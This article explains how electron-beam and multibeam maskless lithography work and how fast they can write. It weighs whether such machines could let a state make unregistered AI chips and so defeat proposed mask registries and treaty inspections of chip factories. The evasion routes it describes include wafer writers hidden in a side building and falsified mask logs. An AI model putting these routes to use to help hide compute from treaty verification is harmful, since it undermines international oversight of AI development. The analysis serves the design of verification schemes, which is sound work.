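# Maskless and electron-beam direct-write lithography as a way around photomask registries

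## What a mask does, and what a registry of masks would show

Maskless lithography methods make computer chips without photomasks, the patterned plates that factories normally use to print each layer of a chip. In the best-known form, electron-beam direct writing, a machine steers a fine beam of electrons across a silicon wafer to draw a pattern from a data file. Researchers and makers of small batches have long used it because they can change a design by changing the file.

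Large AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, and several researchers have proposed international agreements under which inspectors would track every new one. If a factory cannot print a chip without masks, inspectors could use a record of all its masks and the designs they belong to to see what it can make. Such a record would be a mask registry, and a chip whose design is missing from it would be an unregistered chip. Direct writing uses no masks, so it leaves none to register. How much that weakens the idea depends on how fast the machines write, who can buy them and how many AI chips they could produce. No mask registry for AI chips appears to exist, so claims about how one would perform rest on how factories make chips and on published treaty proposals rather than experience.

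### Printing a layer

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. For each layer, the factory coats the wafer, a disc of silicon later cut into chips, with resist, a film that light or electrons change chemically. A scanner then projects the pattern of a mask onto the resist, one rectangle at a time, until copies of the pattern fill the wafer. A liquid developer washes away the exposed resist (or, with some types, the unexposed resist), leaving a stencil. The factory etches away or adds material through the stencil's openings. Then it strips the resist, cleans the wafer and starts on the next layer, which has to line up with the one below.

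This takes weeks. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, an advanced process in 2017 could run to 1,000 steps or more, and factories needed 1 to 1.5 days on average for each masked layer. A chip of the 28 nm node spent roughly 40 days in the factory. (A node is the trade name of a manufacturing generation; the number no longer measures anything on the chip.)

Most scanners use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light and shine it through the mask. The most advanced use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which glass absorbs, so they bounce it off a mirrored mask. In both cases, the optics shrink the mask's pattern as they print it, normally by a factor of four.

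The pattern on a mask differs from the designer's drawing in more than size, though. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nm, far longer than the features it has to print, so the image blurs. Mask makers compensate with optical proximity correction, in which they adjust the edges and corners of shapes and add extra shapes, too small to print themselves, that sharpen the ones nearby. Where the drawn shapes are too close together even for that, they split one layer between two or more masks, which the factory prints in turn. Engineers call this multiple patterning. An inspector comparing a mask with the drawing would therefore find that the two don't match, and might find several masks for a single drawn layer.

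The industry accepts all this because copying a pattern is much faster than drawing it, and with a mask the pattern has to be drawn only once. Semiconductor Engineering reported that a new mask writer, a machine that makes masks with electron beams, took 10 hours to write one mask, down from 30 hours for its predecessors, while a scanner could print 275 wafers in an hour.

### How many masks, and at what price

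All the masks for one design make up a mask set. At 28 nm, a set has 40 to 50 masks, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Multiple patterning then raised the number. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* assumed 90 to 95 masks for the first 7 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. EUV reduced the number at 5 nm, since one EUV exposure can replace several DUV ones.

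TSMC has shown its 5 nm mask count only as a bar on a graph without absolute numbers, so outsiders have had to estimate it. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* measured the bars and found 1.35 times as many masks as at 16 nm; had TSMC stayed with DUV, the ratio would have been 1.91. If a 16 nm set holds about 60 masks, as AnandTech assumed, the 1.35 ratio gives about 81 for 5 nm. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, read the same graph as about 75 and cited an estimate of about 70 by Scotten Jones, who models the costs of chip processes. A range of 70 to 80 seems a fair working estimate.

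A chipmaker without EUV machines would need more masks. Aki Fujimura, who heads the mask-software company D2S, recalls in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some sets exceeded 100 masks before EUV arrived. He expects companies in regions without EUV to need triple or quadruple patterning at 7 nm and below. This would help a registry, because the factories that export controls have cut off from EUV would use the most masks.

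Prices have risen faster than the counts. Jones (2020), in *Economics in the 3D Era*, put a mask set at $1.2 million for 28 nm and $10.5 million for 7 nm. In 2016, Mark Papermaster, AMD's technology chief, gave $2 million and $8–10 million for the same nodes, figures that Baas reproduces in course slides on chip design. SemiAnalysis, in *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, expected 3 nm sets to approach $40 million. These are estimates rather than list prices, but they agree well enough to support the argument based on them.

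That argument is about volume. A $10.5 million mask set adds $105,000 to the cost of each wafer in a run of 100, about $1,050 in a run of 10,000, and $105 in a run of 100,000. In Jones's model, the total cost of a 7 nm wafer is 18 times as high in a run of 100 as in a run of 100,000, which implies that everything apart from the masks costs about $6,000 a wafer. At 28 nm, the wafer costs only five times as much in the smaller run. A chipmaker therefore wants thousands of wafers from every set, and can get them because printing does not use up a mask as it does resist.

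Masks cost more per chip in small runs, which gives direct writing a legitimate market. Harry Levinson, a lithographer on the same panel as Fujimura, mentioned a client whose customer made chips for the military. He said there are only 19 B-2 bombers in the world, so upgrading the whole fleet takes 19 chips plus replacements. A treaty that banned maskless machines outright would harm users like that one.

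### From masks to designs

The case for a registry runs as a chain:

1. Every chip design needs masks of its own.
2. Every mask enters the registry together with the layout that it prints.
3. Every scanner in the factory logs the masks it loads, and inspectors can read the log.
4. No wafer receives its pattern except from a mask.

If all four hold, a log that lists only registered masks means that the factory has made only registered designs. A run with an unregistered mask, or a patterned wafer with no mask to account for it, is a violation. Inspectors could also use the log to check how many chips the factory declares, since a mask that has printed 3,000 wafers has produced 3,000 wafers' worth of one known chip.

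The best-supported of these claims is that designs need their own masks. SemiAnalysis states that every unique chip design requires its own mask set, though two designs can share some generic layers, so the evidence is in the design-specific ones. The registry would also have to track revisions. Intel's Ice Lake server chip went through six before it shipped, and its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had reached twelve by mid-2022, each with at least some new masks. Duplicates are another reason that an unfamiliar mask in the stockroom would often have an innocent explanation. A Micron engineer explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that the company keeps copies of its EUV masks so that the scanners can keep running while staff clean or inspect the originals.

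Matching a mask to its layout is hard, for the reasons given above, but chip designers already do it to protect themselves, since one wrong mask can ruin a project. *Mebes Data Verification* (Garg, Saxena and Kumar, 2012) describes a procedure from the chipmaker Freescale. The design team applies the mask shop's rules for combining and resizing layers to its layout, to work out what the mask should look like. It then converts the mask shop's file to the same format and finds the areas where the two differ. Most of these are optical corrections. The software shrinks every mismatched shape by a set margin and grows it back, which removes the thin slivers left by the corrections. Any shape that remains is on the mask but not in the layout, or the reverse.

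An inspector could run the same test, but the chipmaker would have to hand over its layouts, which are among its most valuable secrets. Because the test compares two files, someone would also have to check the physical plate against the file. The test would miss a change small enough to pass for a correction, though it is hard to see how changes that small could turn a registered phone chip into an AI accelerator. A match shows only that the mask prints the declared layout, so someone would still have to study the layout to decide what the chip is for.

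An automated factory must already log which mask is in which scanner to avoid printing the wrong layer. The registry would open that log to outsiders. But the factory writes the log, and a government that wanted to cheat could have it falsified, so inspectors would probably want their own camera or counter where masks enter the scanner. They would also need access to mask making. Some masks come from merchant suppliers such as Toppan, which work for outside customers, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Photomask Shortages Grow At Mature Nodes*. But most of the costlier EUV masks come from chipmakers' in-house shops, according to Fujimura in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025). Registration for the most advanced chips would therefore have to begin inside the company being inspected.

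These are all problems of access and honesty, familiar from other kinds of arms control. Direct writing poses a different problem because it can make chips without a physical mask, which a mask registry assumes is impossible. A mask is an object that someone has to make, store and load, and inspectors can count and seal it. A wafer writer, a machine that writes directly on wafers with one or more electron beams, takes its pattern from a file that the operator can swap or delete. A factory could therefore make unregistered chips even if its mask log were complete and accurate.

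For ordinary commercial production, the assumption looks safe well into the next decade. TrendForce's *ASML Expands High-NA EUV Push with TSMC, Samsung and Intel* (2026) describes plans by the scanner maker ASML and the three leading chipmakers to have a pilot line for larger, 12-inch masks by 2031 and scanners using them in advanced production by 2033. Companies that expected to give up masks would be unlikely to plan this. But a state trying to evade a treaty would accept costs that no commercial factory could bear.

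### What published proposals ask of chip factories

Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the fullest list of factory measures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. They note that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Key producers would register their sites with a central verifier, and firms along the supply chain would document each transfer and storage of components. Inspectors would visit the factories, install cameras, interview employees and audit inventories to confirm the declared capacity and catch unauthorised production. Scher and Thiergart rate these inspections as highly feasible within a year, given the political will. Experts from several countries would evaluate chip designs and test randomly chosen chips against them. Intelligence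 agencies and an international body would track major inputs, including EUV machines.

Design evaluation comes closest to a mask registry, but it has a narrower purpose. Scher and Thiergart want it in case a treaty requires on-chip controls, such as a circuit that reports the chip's location, and inspectors need assurance that the chip has no built-in way around them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise requires that the manufactured hardware match its claimed design and that the claimed design be free of backdoors. A mask registry would help inspectors check that the hardware matches the design, but it wouldn't help them find backdoors in the design itself.

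*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closest to the aim of a mask registry. It discusses AI chips with a secure, tamper-resistant processor that enforces agreed rules. It also proposes a register of chip factories, with random inspections to check that their production lines are not making unregistered AI-relevant chips. The entry does not say how an inspector would recognise such a chip when it is half-made and among thousands of similar wafers. The inspector might identify it from its masks, or by examining sample chips, possibly midway through production, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues propose in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They would also have inspectors estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. They foresee that a factory could evade these checks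 by concealing some of its manufacturing capability, which could include a wafer writer in a side building.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a scheme based on nuclear inspections that is explicitly hypothetical and not a policy suggestion. At advanced chip factories, it includes accounts of chips and chip-making machines, searches for undeclared machines, permanent monitoring of the gates, and instruments in the production line. A mask log could count as one of those instruments, though Baker does not list it. The scheme also includes "design information verification", which in nuclear safeguards means checking that a plant matches its declared plans, so it concerns the factory and not the product.

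*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would track newly made AI chips and put export controls on the inputs to chip manufacture. The treaty would also ban anyone from holding computing capacity equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators outside monitored facilities. Because that limit is so low, even a very small unregistered production run of chips would matter.

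None of the factory measures described here mentions masks. Existing US export controls do cover certain masks, as well as direct-writing electron-beam machines above a stated precision, according to the text reproduced in the distributor Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A ECCN categories*. But export controls govern what crosses a border and don't record what a factory prints. The mask registry is best understood as an extension of the published proposals, one way of carrying out the inspections they call for, and no government has adopted it. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert chip production for years. Their caveat most relevant to direct writing is that the value of supply-chain tracking depends on "whether alternative chip production pathways become viable".

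## How an electron beam writes a chip layer, and what limits its speed

The viability of direct writing for making chips depends mostly on speed. Electron beams have drawn patterns since the 1970s, and according to de Boer (2023) in *Multi e-beam direct write*, the limitation was throughput, never resolution. At the usual voltages, electrons have wavelengths of a few thousandths of a nanometre, so the diffraction that blurs a scanner's image hardly matters. But the beam takes time to deliver the required electric charge to every part of the pattern.

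### From layout file to corrected pattern

A layout file describes each layer of a chip as polygons. Software cuts a layer's polygons into simple shapes and turns those into instructions for where to point the beam, when to switch it on and for how long. The cutting introduces small errors. Hougs, Knudsen and colleagues (2025), in *Measurements, simulations, and models of the point-spread function of electron-beam lithography*, explain that a machine with a round beam fills each shape with a grid of separate shots, so an edge that falls between two grid points ends up slightly out of place. A finer grid shrinks the error, but most machines can't step by less than a nanometre. The only robust fix is to draw everything as rectangles that line up with the grid and measure a whole number of steps, and chip layouts already consist mostly of rectangles.

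The harder correction is for electrons that stray. Most pass straight through the resist, which is only a few hundred nanometres thick, and collide with atoms in the silicon underneath. Some bounce back up and expose the resist tens of micrometres from where they went in. As a result, every shape adds a little dose to its neighbours, which engineers call the proximity effect. (Dose is the charge per unit area, in microcoulombs per square centimetre, or µC/cm².)

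Hougs and colleagues measured how far the electrons stray. Their machine accelerated electrons through 150 kilovolts (kV) onto silicon coated with 180 nm of resist. They began by exposing large squares at different doses to find the lowest one that cleared the resist completely, which was 225 µC/cm². Then they fired single shots at isolated points, with charges from one femtocoulomb to five microcoulombs, developed the resist and measured the holes. The resist at the rim of each hole must have received exactly the clearing dose, D₀. A hole of radius r₀ made by a charge q therefore gives one point on a curve:

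Ψ(r₀) = D₀ / q

Ψ(r), the point-spread function, is the fraction of the charge that takes effect per unit area at a distance r from the beam. Correction software has commonly approximated it as the sum of two bell curves, a narrow one for electrons near the beam and a wide one for those that come back from the silicon:

Ψ(r) = 1/[π(1 + η)] × [(1/α²) exp(−r²/α²) + (η/β²) exp(−r²/β²)]

Here α and β set the two widths, and η is the ratio of the dose in the wide curve to the dose in the narrow one. On silicon, Hougs and colleagues found a β of 59 µm and an η of 0.67, so about 40 per cent of the dose is in the wide curve. The two-curve model worked at long range but was wrong by up to four orders of magnitude at intermediate distances. Replacing the narrow curve with a power law gave a far better fit.

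In the middle of a large filled area, electrons returning from all sides add to the dose, so the beam only needs to deliver D₀. A small isolated shape lacks this extra dose and needs 1 + η times as much from the beam, about 375 µC/cm² in this case. The correction software therefore gives each shape its own dose, and engineers adjust the outlines of shapes where changing the dose isn't enough. They still do some of this work by trial and error. Hougs and colleagues argue that relying on the two-curve model now limits how fine a pattern people can write.

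Scattering also depends on the material underneath. On indium phosphide, which is denser than silicon, β fell to 23 µm and η rose to 1.16. A half-finished chip with several layers of metal wiring would presumably also scatter electrons differently from bare silicon, so the correction for an upper layer would have to allow for the layers below it.

### Spots, rectangles and characters

Electrons leave a source at the top of the machine, and electric and magnetic lenses focus them into a beam on their way down. The source and its lenses together are called a column. The source runs all the time, so a pair of charged plates switches the beam off by bending it into a metal stop. Other deflectors steer the beam across the wafer. Machines differ in how much of the pattern each shot covers.

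A spot beam is a single point, a few nanometres wide in the best machines, that fills in shapes dot by dot. It can draw almost anything, which suits research laboratories, but it carries very little current. Hougs and colleagues used 10 nanoamperes for their larger exposures and 0.1 nanoamperes for the small ones.

A variable-shaped beam exposes a whole rectangle in one shot. The beam passes through one opening, which makes it uniform, and then a second, which trims it to the required size. *E-BLOW* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2015) describes how software breaks the entire layout into such rectangles, which the machine prints one at a time. The method's speed is limited because the beam's current density (its current per unit area) is fixed. *Electron multibeam technology for mask and wafer writing* (Platzgummer, Klein and Loeschner, 2013) gives 400 amperes per square centimetre for the strongest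 mask writers of the time. At that density, a dose of 100 µC/cm² takes a quarter of a microsecond whatever the size of the rectangle, plus the time the deflectors need to settle. A square 100 nm wide receives 40 nanoamperes during the shot, and one 20 nm wide receives 1.6. So as features shrink, the machine has to fire more shots, and each shot covers less area. Platzgummer and colleagues argued that shaped-beam mask writers could no longer keep up. They worked for IMS Nanofabrication, which was developing a rival machine, but these figures support their argument.

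Character projection replaces the second opening with a stencil that contains complete shapes, such as a logic cell that the design uses repeatedly. The machine prints any shape on the stencil in one shot and builds all other shapes from rectangles. In Yu and colleagues' model, a shape made of n rectangles that appears t times takes t × n shots without the stencil and t shots with it. A cell of 12 rectangles that appears a million times would drop from 12 million shots to one million.

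Even a stencil with more than 4,000 characters, the number Yu and colleagues consider for machines with many columns, can't hold every pattern in a modern chip. They also proved that choosing and packing the best set of characters is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case quickly, so their software looks for a nearly optimal set.

Stencils matter for a mask registry because manufacturers make them in much the same way as masks. A character-projection machine leaves a patterned plate for inspectors to find. But a plate of common logic cells could serve many designs, so inspectors would learn little from it about any one of them.

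A multibeam column splits the electrons into many spot beams that switch on and off independently. In the prototype mask writer that Platzgummer and colleagues built, a beam 25 mm wide hit a plate with 512 × 512 holes, which split it into 262,144 small beams. A deflector at each hole could switch its beam off by steering it into a stop. Lenses then shrank the array 200-fold, producing beams 20 nm wide in a field 82 µm across. The beams overlapped on a 5 nm grid, so each point received up to 16 exposures and the machine could tolerate up to 100 dead beams scattered across the array.

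### Moving the wafer and finding the layer below

The deflectors can reach only a small patch of the wafer, so a stage moves the wafer under the column to expose the rest. Some machines stop the stage at each patch, but the multibeam prototype wrote stripes 82 µm wide while the stage moved at constant speed. A 300 mm wafer would need almost 3,700 such stripes, with a total length of about 860 metres. The pattern has to line up accurately where stripes or patches meet, which engineers call stitching. The joins can be visible even in a simple test. When Hougs and colleagues exposed squares at close to the clearing dose, the overlaps between patches appeared as a mesh under the microscope.

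The new layer also has to line up with the one below it, an alignment engineers call overlay. The machine scans its beam over marks made in an earlier layer and detects the electrons that bounce back. From these it calculates how far the wafer has shifted, turned or stretched, and adjusts the pattern to match. Direct writing has an advantage because software can distort the pattern separately for each chip.

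Slow writing makes the alignment hard to hold, though. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree Celsius, so a 300 mm wafer that warms by a thousandth of a degree grows by 0.8 nm from edge to edge. Van Gerven's *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* reports a machine-matched overlay of 0.9 nm for ASML's NXE:3800E EUV scanner. The scanner has to hold that accuracy for seconds, but an electron-beam writer might have to hold it for hours, so it would need to stop occasionally to remeasure the wafer's alignment marks.

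Development follows, as it does after exposure in a scanner. Developing the resist for longer can modestly reduce writing time by lowering the dose needed to clear it. When Hougs and colleagues extended development from one minute to three, the clearing dose fell from 225 to 175 µC/cm².

### The time to write one layer

Current is charge per second, so the writing time is the total charge divided by the current, plus overhead:

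t = D × A × ρ / I + t₀

D is the dose, A the area of the wafer, ρ the pattern density (the fraction of the area that the beam exposes), I the beam current, and t₀ the time for loading, alignment, stage movement and settling.

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². At 100 µC/cm² and half coverage, one layer needs 35,350 microcoulombs. A current of one microampere (µA) delivers that in 35,350 seconds, or about 9.8 hours, excluding overhead. The table gives the same calculation for other currents. The last two rows describe arrangements that Platzgummer and colleagues outlined for wafer writing. The times in the bottom row are averages for a group of machines working on different wafers.

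| Beam current | Where it occurs | Half coverage | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nanoamperes | Spot beam used by Hougs and colleagues | 41 days | 82 days |
| 0.1 µA | Shaped-beam mask writer, average | 4.1 days | 8.2 days |
| 1 µA | Multibeam mask-writer column, maximum | 9.8 hours | 19.6 hours |
| 200 µA | 50 to 100 small columns above one wafer | 2.9 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| 2 milliamperes | 10 to 20 such machines together | 18 seconds | 35 seconds |

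A spot beam or shaped beam can skip the empty parts of a pattern, so a sparse layer takes less time. A multibeam machine that sweeps the wafer at constant speed throws away the current it doesn't use and takes as long over the empty parts as the full ones, so its write time is the one in the full-coverage column (ρ = 1), even for a sparse layer.

The formula is consistent with a published figure. Platzgummer and colleagues say that 100 wafers per hour requires more than 2 milliamperes. That rate leaves 36 seconds per wafer, so at full coverage and 100 µC/cm², the current has to be 70,700 microcoulombs divided by 36 seconds, or just under 2 milliamperes. Six seconds of overhead per wafer would raise it to about 2.4 milliamperes.

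Judging by their figures for masks, the formula alone seems optimistic. According to ASML, its EUV scanners print fields of up to 26 by 33 mm. The pattern on the mask is four times as large in each direction, so it covers 137 cm². At 100 µC/cm² and 1 µA, the formula gives 3.8 hours to write that area at full coverage, whereas Platzgummer and colleagues promised a mask in 10 hours. They may have left a generous margin, but much of the difference probably comes from overhead and imperfect use of the beam, which would also slow a wafer writer.

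### Why the current can't simply go up

Electrons repel one another, so the more of them share a column, the more they push each other off course. At 50 kV, an electron travels a metre in about eight billionths of a second. In a column of that length, a current of 1 µA puts some 50,000 electrons in flight at any moment, and 2 mA would put 100 million. Part of the repulsion spreads the beam evenly, like a weak lens, and refocusing can correct it. The rest comes from chance encounters between individual electrons, which no lens can correct, so the spot widens and the pattern blurs. Parker, Brodie and McCoy (2000), in *High-throughput NGL electron-beam direct-write lithography system*, identify these space-charge effects as the limit on both throughput and resolution when many beams share a single column.

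Splitting the current into many beams helps somewhat, because it keeps the electrons apart for much of the journey, but they still crowd together as the lenses shrink the array. The prototype that Platzgummer and colleagues built had a blur of about 5 nm (one standard deviation), and they considered the contribution from repulsion very small. But they planned to put at most 1 µA through the production version. To reach 2 milliamperes, they suggested shrinking the columns until 50 to 100 fitted above a single wafer, each carrying 1 to 4 µA, and running 10 to 20 of these machines side by side. In practice, higher throughput means more columns, and engineers have to keep all of them matched in position, focus and dose.

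Heat is another problem. Writing a full wafer at 100 µC/cm² and 50 kV delivers about 3,500 joules, enough to warm the wafer by some 40 °C if none of the heat escaped. By comparison, an EUV exposure at 30 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) delivers about 21 joules. A machine that takes all day to write a wafer has plenty of time to cool it, but one that finished in 36 seconds would have to remove nearly 100 watts while keeping the temperature steady to within a tiny fraction of a degree.

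### Why the dose can't simply come down

Halving the dose would halve the exposure time, and some resists need much less than 100 µC/cm². But electrons arrive at random. One electron carries 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so at 100 µC/cm² about 620 of them land on a square 10 nm wide. The number varies from square to square by roughly its square root, which here is 25, or 4 per cent. At 10 µC/cm², only about 62 electrons land on the square and the variation rises to 13 per cent. This variation, called shot noise, makes the edges of shapes ragged, and where lines are narrow and close together, a ragged edge can break one line or join two.

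Mask makers have already had to raise the dose for this reason. Platzgummer and colleagues reported that the newest masks needed 5 to 10 times the previous dose, up to 100 µC/cm², to keep the edges smooth enough. In their simulations of 30 nm lines at that dose, a total blur of 5 to 7.5 nm gave the best results, rather than the sharpest possible beam, presumably because a little blur averages out the noise.

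Dose figures for masks may understate what a wafer writer needs. When a scanner shrinks the mask's pattern, it also shrinks the rough edges. A wafer writer draws at final size, so any roughness the beam leaves stays at full size. For the finest layers of an advanced chip, 100 µC/cm² is therefore probably a low estimate. Coarser layers could use a lower dose.

In simulations from 5 to 150 kV, Hougs and colleagues found that the dose needed to clear the resist rises almost in proportion to the beam voltage, because faster electrons leave less of their energy in the resist. A low-voltage machine can therefore clear the resist with a fraction of the charge, but this creates a different problem, because with fewer electrons, each one has a larger effect on the exposure.

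Mack (2019), in *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?*, works out a minimum for the number of chemical events that reliable writing requires. Take the smallest volume of resist that the machine can write, and suppose that the beam causes N events in it on average. The actual number varies with a standard deviation of √N. Suppose too that the volume fails to develop properly if fewer than half the expected events occur. To keep such failures to one in a billion, N/2 has to lie six standard deviations below the average:

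N − 6√N = N/2, so √N = 12 and N = 144

These are events in the resist, and one electron may cause several or none, so the result doesn't translate directly into a dose. One in a billion isn't very strict, because a square centimetre contains a trillion squares 10 nm wide. The required number of events, N, doesn't depend on the size of the volume, so if features shrink, the same 144 events have to take place in less resist.

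Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law Part 2* gives an empirical version of this trade-off for EUV resists, in which R³ × L² × S is constant, where R is the resolution, L the edge roughness and S the dose. At a given resolution, halving the roughness takes four times the dose.

### The data stream

A maskless machine also has to receive the pattern as data again for every wafer. On a 5 nm grid, a 300 mm wafer has 2.8 × 10¹⁵ points. If each point is either on or off, one layer takes 2.8 petabits, or about 350 terabytes. Writing one wafer per hour requires 0.8 terabits per second, and writing 100 per hour requires almost 80.

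Each grid point needs at least one bit of data. *Hardware implementation of Block GC3 lossless compression algorithm for direct-write lithography systems* (2010) estimates that writing one wafer layer per minute with 22 nm pixels requires 12 terabits per second. That is about five bits per pixel, enough for 32 dose levels. Intermediate doses let a machine place an edge between two grid points. The IMS prototype could move an edge in steps of 0.1 nm on a 5 nm beam grid by varying its overlapping exposures.

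The original layout file is far smaller, because it stores only the corners of each polygon and can store a repeated cell once. In *Lossless Layout Image Compression Algorithms for Electron-Beam Direct-Write Lithography*, Chaudhary, Luo and colleagues (2015) expect commercial machines to need terabits of data per second and propose sending the pattern compressed. The circuits that decompress it must be very fast and fairly simple.

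Data rate is probably the easiest limit to overcome for anyone willing to write slowly. A machine that takes 9.8 hours to write a layer needs about 80 gigabits per second on the one-bit grid, which ordinary data-centre networking can carry. This limit also eases as computing equipment gets faster, while the limits set by the electron's charge do not.

### Tennant's law

In the mid-1990s, Donald Tennant compared a wide range of lithography methods and found that the area they could write per second was proportional to the fifth power of their resolution:

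A = k × R⁵

The area an electron beam can write per second, A, depends on the feature size, R, according to the formula A = kR⁵. With A in square nanometres per second and R in nanometres, k was about 4.3 in 1995. Because of the fifth power, halving the feature size makes writing 32 times slower.

The law is a poor guide to what a future machine could do, because its constant has grown so much since 1995. With the 1995 constant, a machine with a resolution of 30 nm would take about 21 years to write one layer on a 300 mm wafer. A multibeam column delivering 1 µA at 100 µC/cm² covers a square millimetre per second, nearly 10,000 times as fast, and the IMS prototype printed 30 nm lines in the type of resist that mask makers use. The law is more useful for estimating how much finer features slow writing. Because speed varies with the fifth power of resolution, a 10,000-fold improvement in the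 constant allows only a 6.3-fold reduction in feature size at the same speed.

Mack attributes two of the five powers to geometry and three to shot noise. Halving a pixel's width quadruples the number of pixels to write. A pixel half as wide, in resist half as thick, also has an eighth of the volume but needs the same number of events, so a beam of the same intensity has to stay on it eight times as long. Total writing time therefore rises by a factor of 32, or two to the fifth power.

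The time formula contains no feature size, but feature size affects both the dose and the current. To cause the same number of events in a smaller volume, the dose has to rise as 1/R³. The current in a single spot of fixed intensity also falls in proportion to R² as the spot narrows. A multibeam machine can keep its total current constant by adding beams, but it still needs the higher dose. Mack reaches the same result: even if the number of pixels written at once grows to compensate, throughput falls eightfold with every halving of feature size, unless engineers find a way to raise the intensity. With a single spot, it falls by a factor of 32. Both figures assume that noise limits the dose, which may not be true for the coarser layers of a chip.

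### Why a scanner is so much faster

Optical scanners escaped Tennant's law for decades. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* describes a DUV scanner that prints 330 wafers per hour at a resolution of 38 nm. It is an immersion scanner, which uses a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* gives a rate of 295 wafers per hour for a model aimed at advanced chips. Sustained output is lower than these peak rates. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* reports that some immersion machines have processed more than 6,000 wafers in a day, or about 250 per hour.

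EUV scanners are slower. Klaus Hummler, ASML's technical lead for the light source of the NXE:3800E, says the scanner prints 220 wafers per hour. Van Gerven adds that this rate assumes a dose of 30 mJ/cm², at which the previous model printed 160. The EXE:5200B, a newer type of EUV scanner that resolves finer detail, prints up to 175 wafers per hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

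A 1 µA column takes 9.8 hours to write one layer at half coverage on one wafer. In that time, the fastest of these DUV machines could print the layer on about 3,200 wafers, and the NXE:3800E could print it on about 2,200.

Most of the difference comes from how much of the pattern the machine prints at once. Mack estimates that an immersion scanner exposes about 10¹¹ pixels simultaneously, in a strip 26 mm long and 8 mm wide, while the multibeam prototype had 262,144 beams. The mask holds the whole pattern, so the scanner needs no stream of pattern data. Photons don't repel one another because they have no charge, so a brighter source doesn't blur the image as a stronger electron current does.

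ASML has also cut the time between exposures by giving its scanners two wafer tables. *TWINSCAN* (Timings, 2021) describes how the machine exposes the wafer on one table while it aligns and maps the next wafer on the other, and then swaps the tables. A wafer writer could do the same, but it would save only a few seconds of alignment on a job that takes hours.

EUV scanners also slow down as the dose rises. ASML rated an earlier model, the NXE:3400C, at 170 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at 30, so the extra dose added about 5.5 seconds per wafer. If exposure time rises in proportion to dose, the scanner spent about 11 seconds exposing each wafer at the lower dose and 10 seconds on everything else. The formula for exposure time is similar to the one for an electron beam, with the power of the light source in place of the current. Mack expects shot noise to push EUV towards Tennant's law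 as well. He estimates that a new generation with features 0.7 times the size needs about three times the light to keep the same throughput.

So far, ASML has supplied more light. The source in its first prototype scanner, released in 2010, produced one watt, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. By 2018, it had reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers per hour, and in April 2025 the company demonstrated 1,000 watts. The source fires a laser at tin droplets to make light, and much of the latest gain came from hitting 100,000 droplets per second instead of 60,000. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML expects this to allow 330 wafers per hour by 2030.

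EUV began about as slowly as direct writing. Its 2006 research prototype processed 0.05 wafers per hour, according to Optics.org's *EUV lithography* (2018). At that rate, one wafer takes 20 hours, almost exactly as long as a 1 µA multibeam column would take at full coverage. A slow start doesn't show that a method will stay slow, but EUV engineers could speed up a whole scanner by strengthening its one light source, while the builders of a wafer writer would have to add and align more columns for each increase in current.

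## Multibeam wafer writers built before 2020, and why they stopped

Several companies took on that task between 2000 and 2018, each with its own way of getting more electrons onto the wafer without blurring the pattern. When Platzgummer and colleagues compared the designs in 2013, every team was still trying to write with a total current of 1 to 4 µA. That was 10 to 40 times the average current of the best single-beam mask writer, but at most about a five-hundredth of the current needed for 100 wafers per hour. The designs differed mainly in where they switched the beams on and off and in how long the electrons travelled close together.

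### Where the beams split and switch

IMS Nanofabrication, the Austrian company that built the prototype mask writer described earlier, sends all 262,144 of its beams down one column and switches them at the plate that forms them. The electrons pass the plate at 5 kV and reach 50 kV afterwards. At the lower voltage, they don't produce X-rays that would damage the plate's circuits, which last more than two and a half years on average. Because all the beams share the same lenses, repulsion between electrons limits the current. *MBMW-101* (Klein and Platzgummer, 2016) gives a maximum current density of 1 ampere per square centimetre. With 262,144 beams, each 20 nm wide, the total current is about 1 µA.

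KLA-Tencor, an American maker of inspection equipment, used a kind of mirror instead of the plate of holes in its design, Reflective Electron Beam Lithography (REBL). *Multiple-electron-beam direct-write comes of age*, an SPIE article by Burn Lin, then a research vice-president at TSMC, explains how it works. A gun fires a beam of electrons at a slant into a set of lenses, which bend the beam to meet a chip head-on and slow it almost to a stop. Small metal pads cover the chip's surface. A pad at about minus 2 volts reflects the electrons back through the lenses to the wafer, while a pad near zero volts absorbs them. Ordinary chip circuits can switch two volts very quickly. *New advances with REBL for maskless high-throughput EBDW lithography*, by Petric, Bevis and colleagues, describes a chip with more than a million of these pads.

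REBL's electrons also shared one set of lenses, so repulsion again limited the current. Lin points out that a column can carry more current when writing coarse features, because they tolerate more blur. For fine features, KLA-Tencor planned to mount up to 36 columns, each only 10 cm across, over several moving wafers. Lin argued that this would be cheap, because an electron column costs several hundred thousand dollars, while a scanner's optics cost tens of millions. But a column at a hundredth of the price still has to write a hundredth as many wafers, or two to three per hour, to break even.

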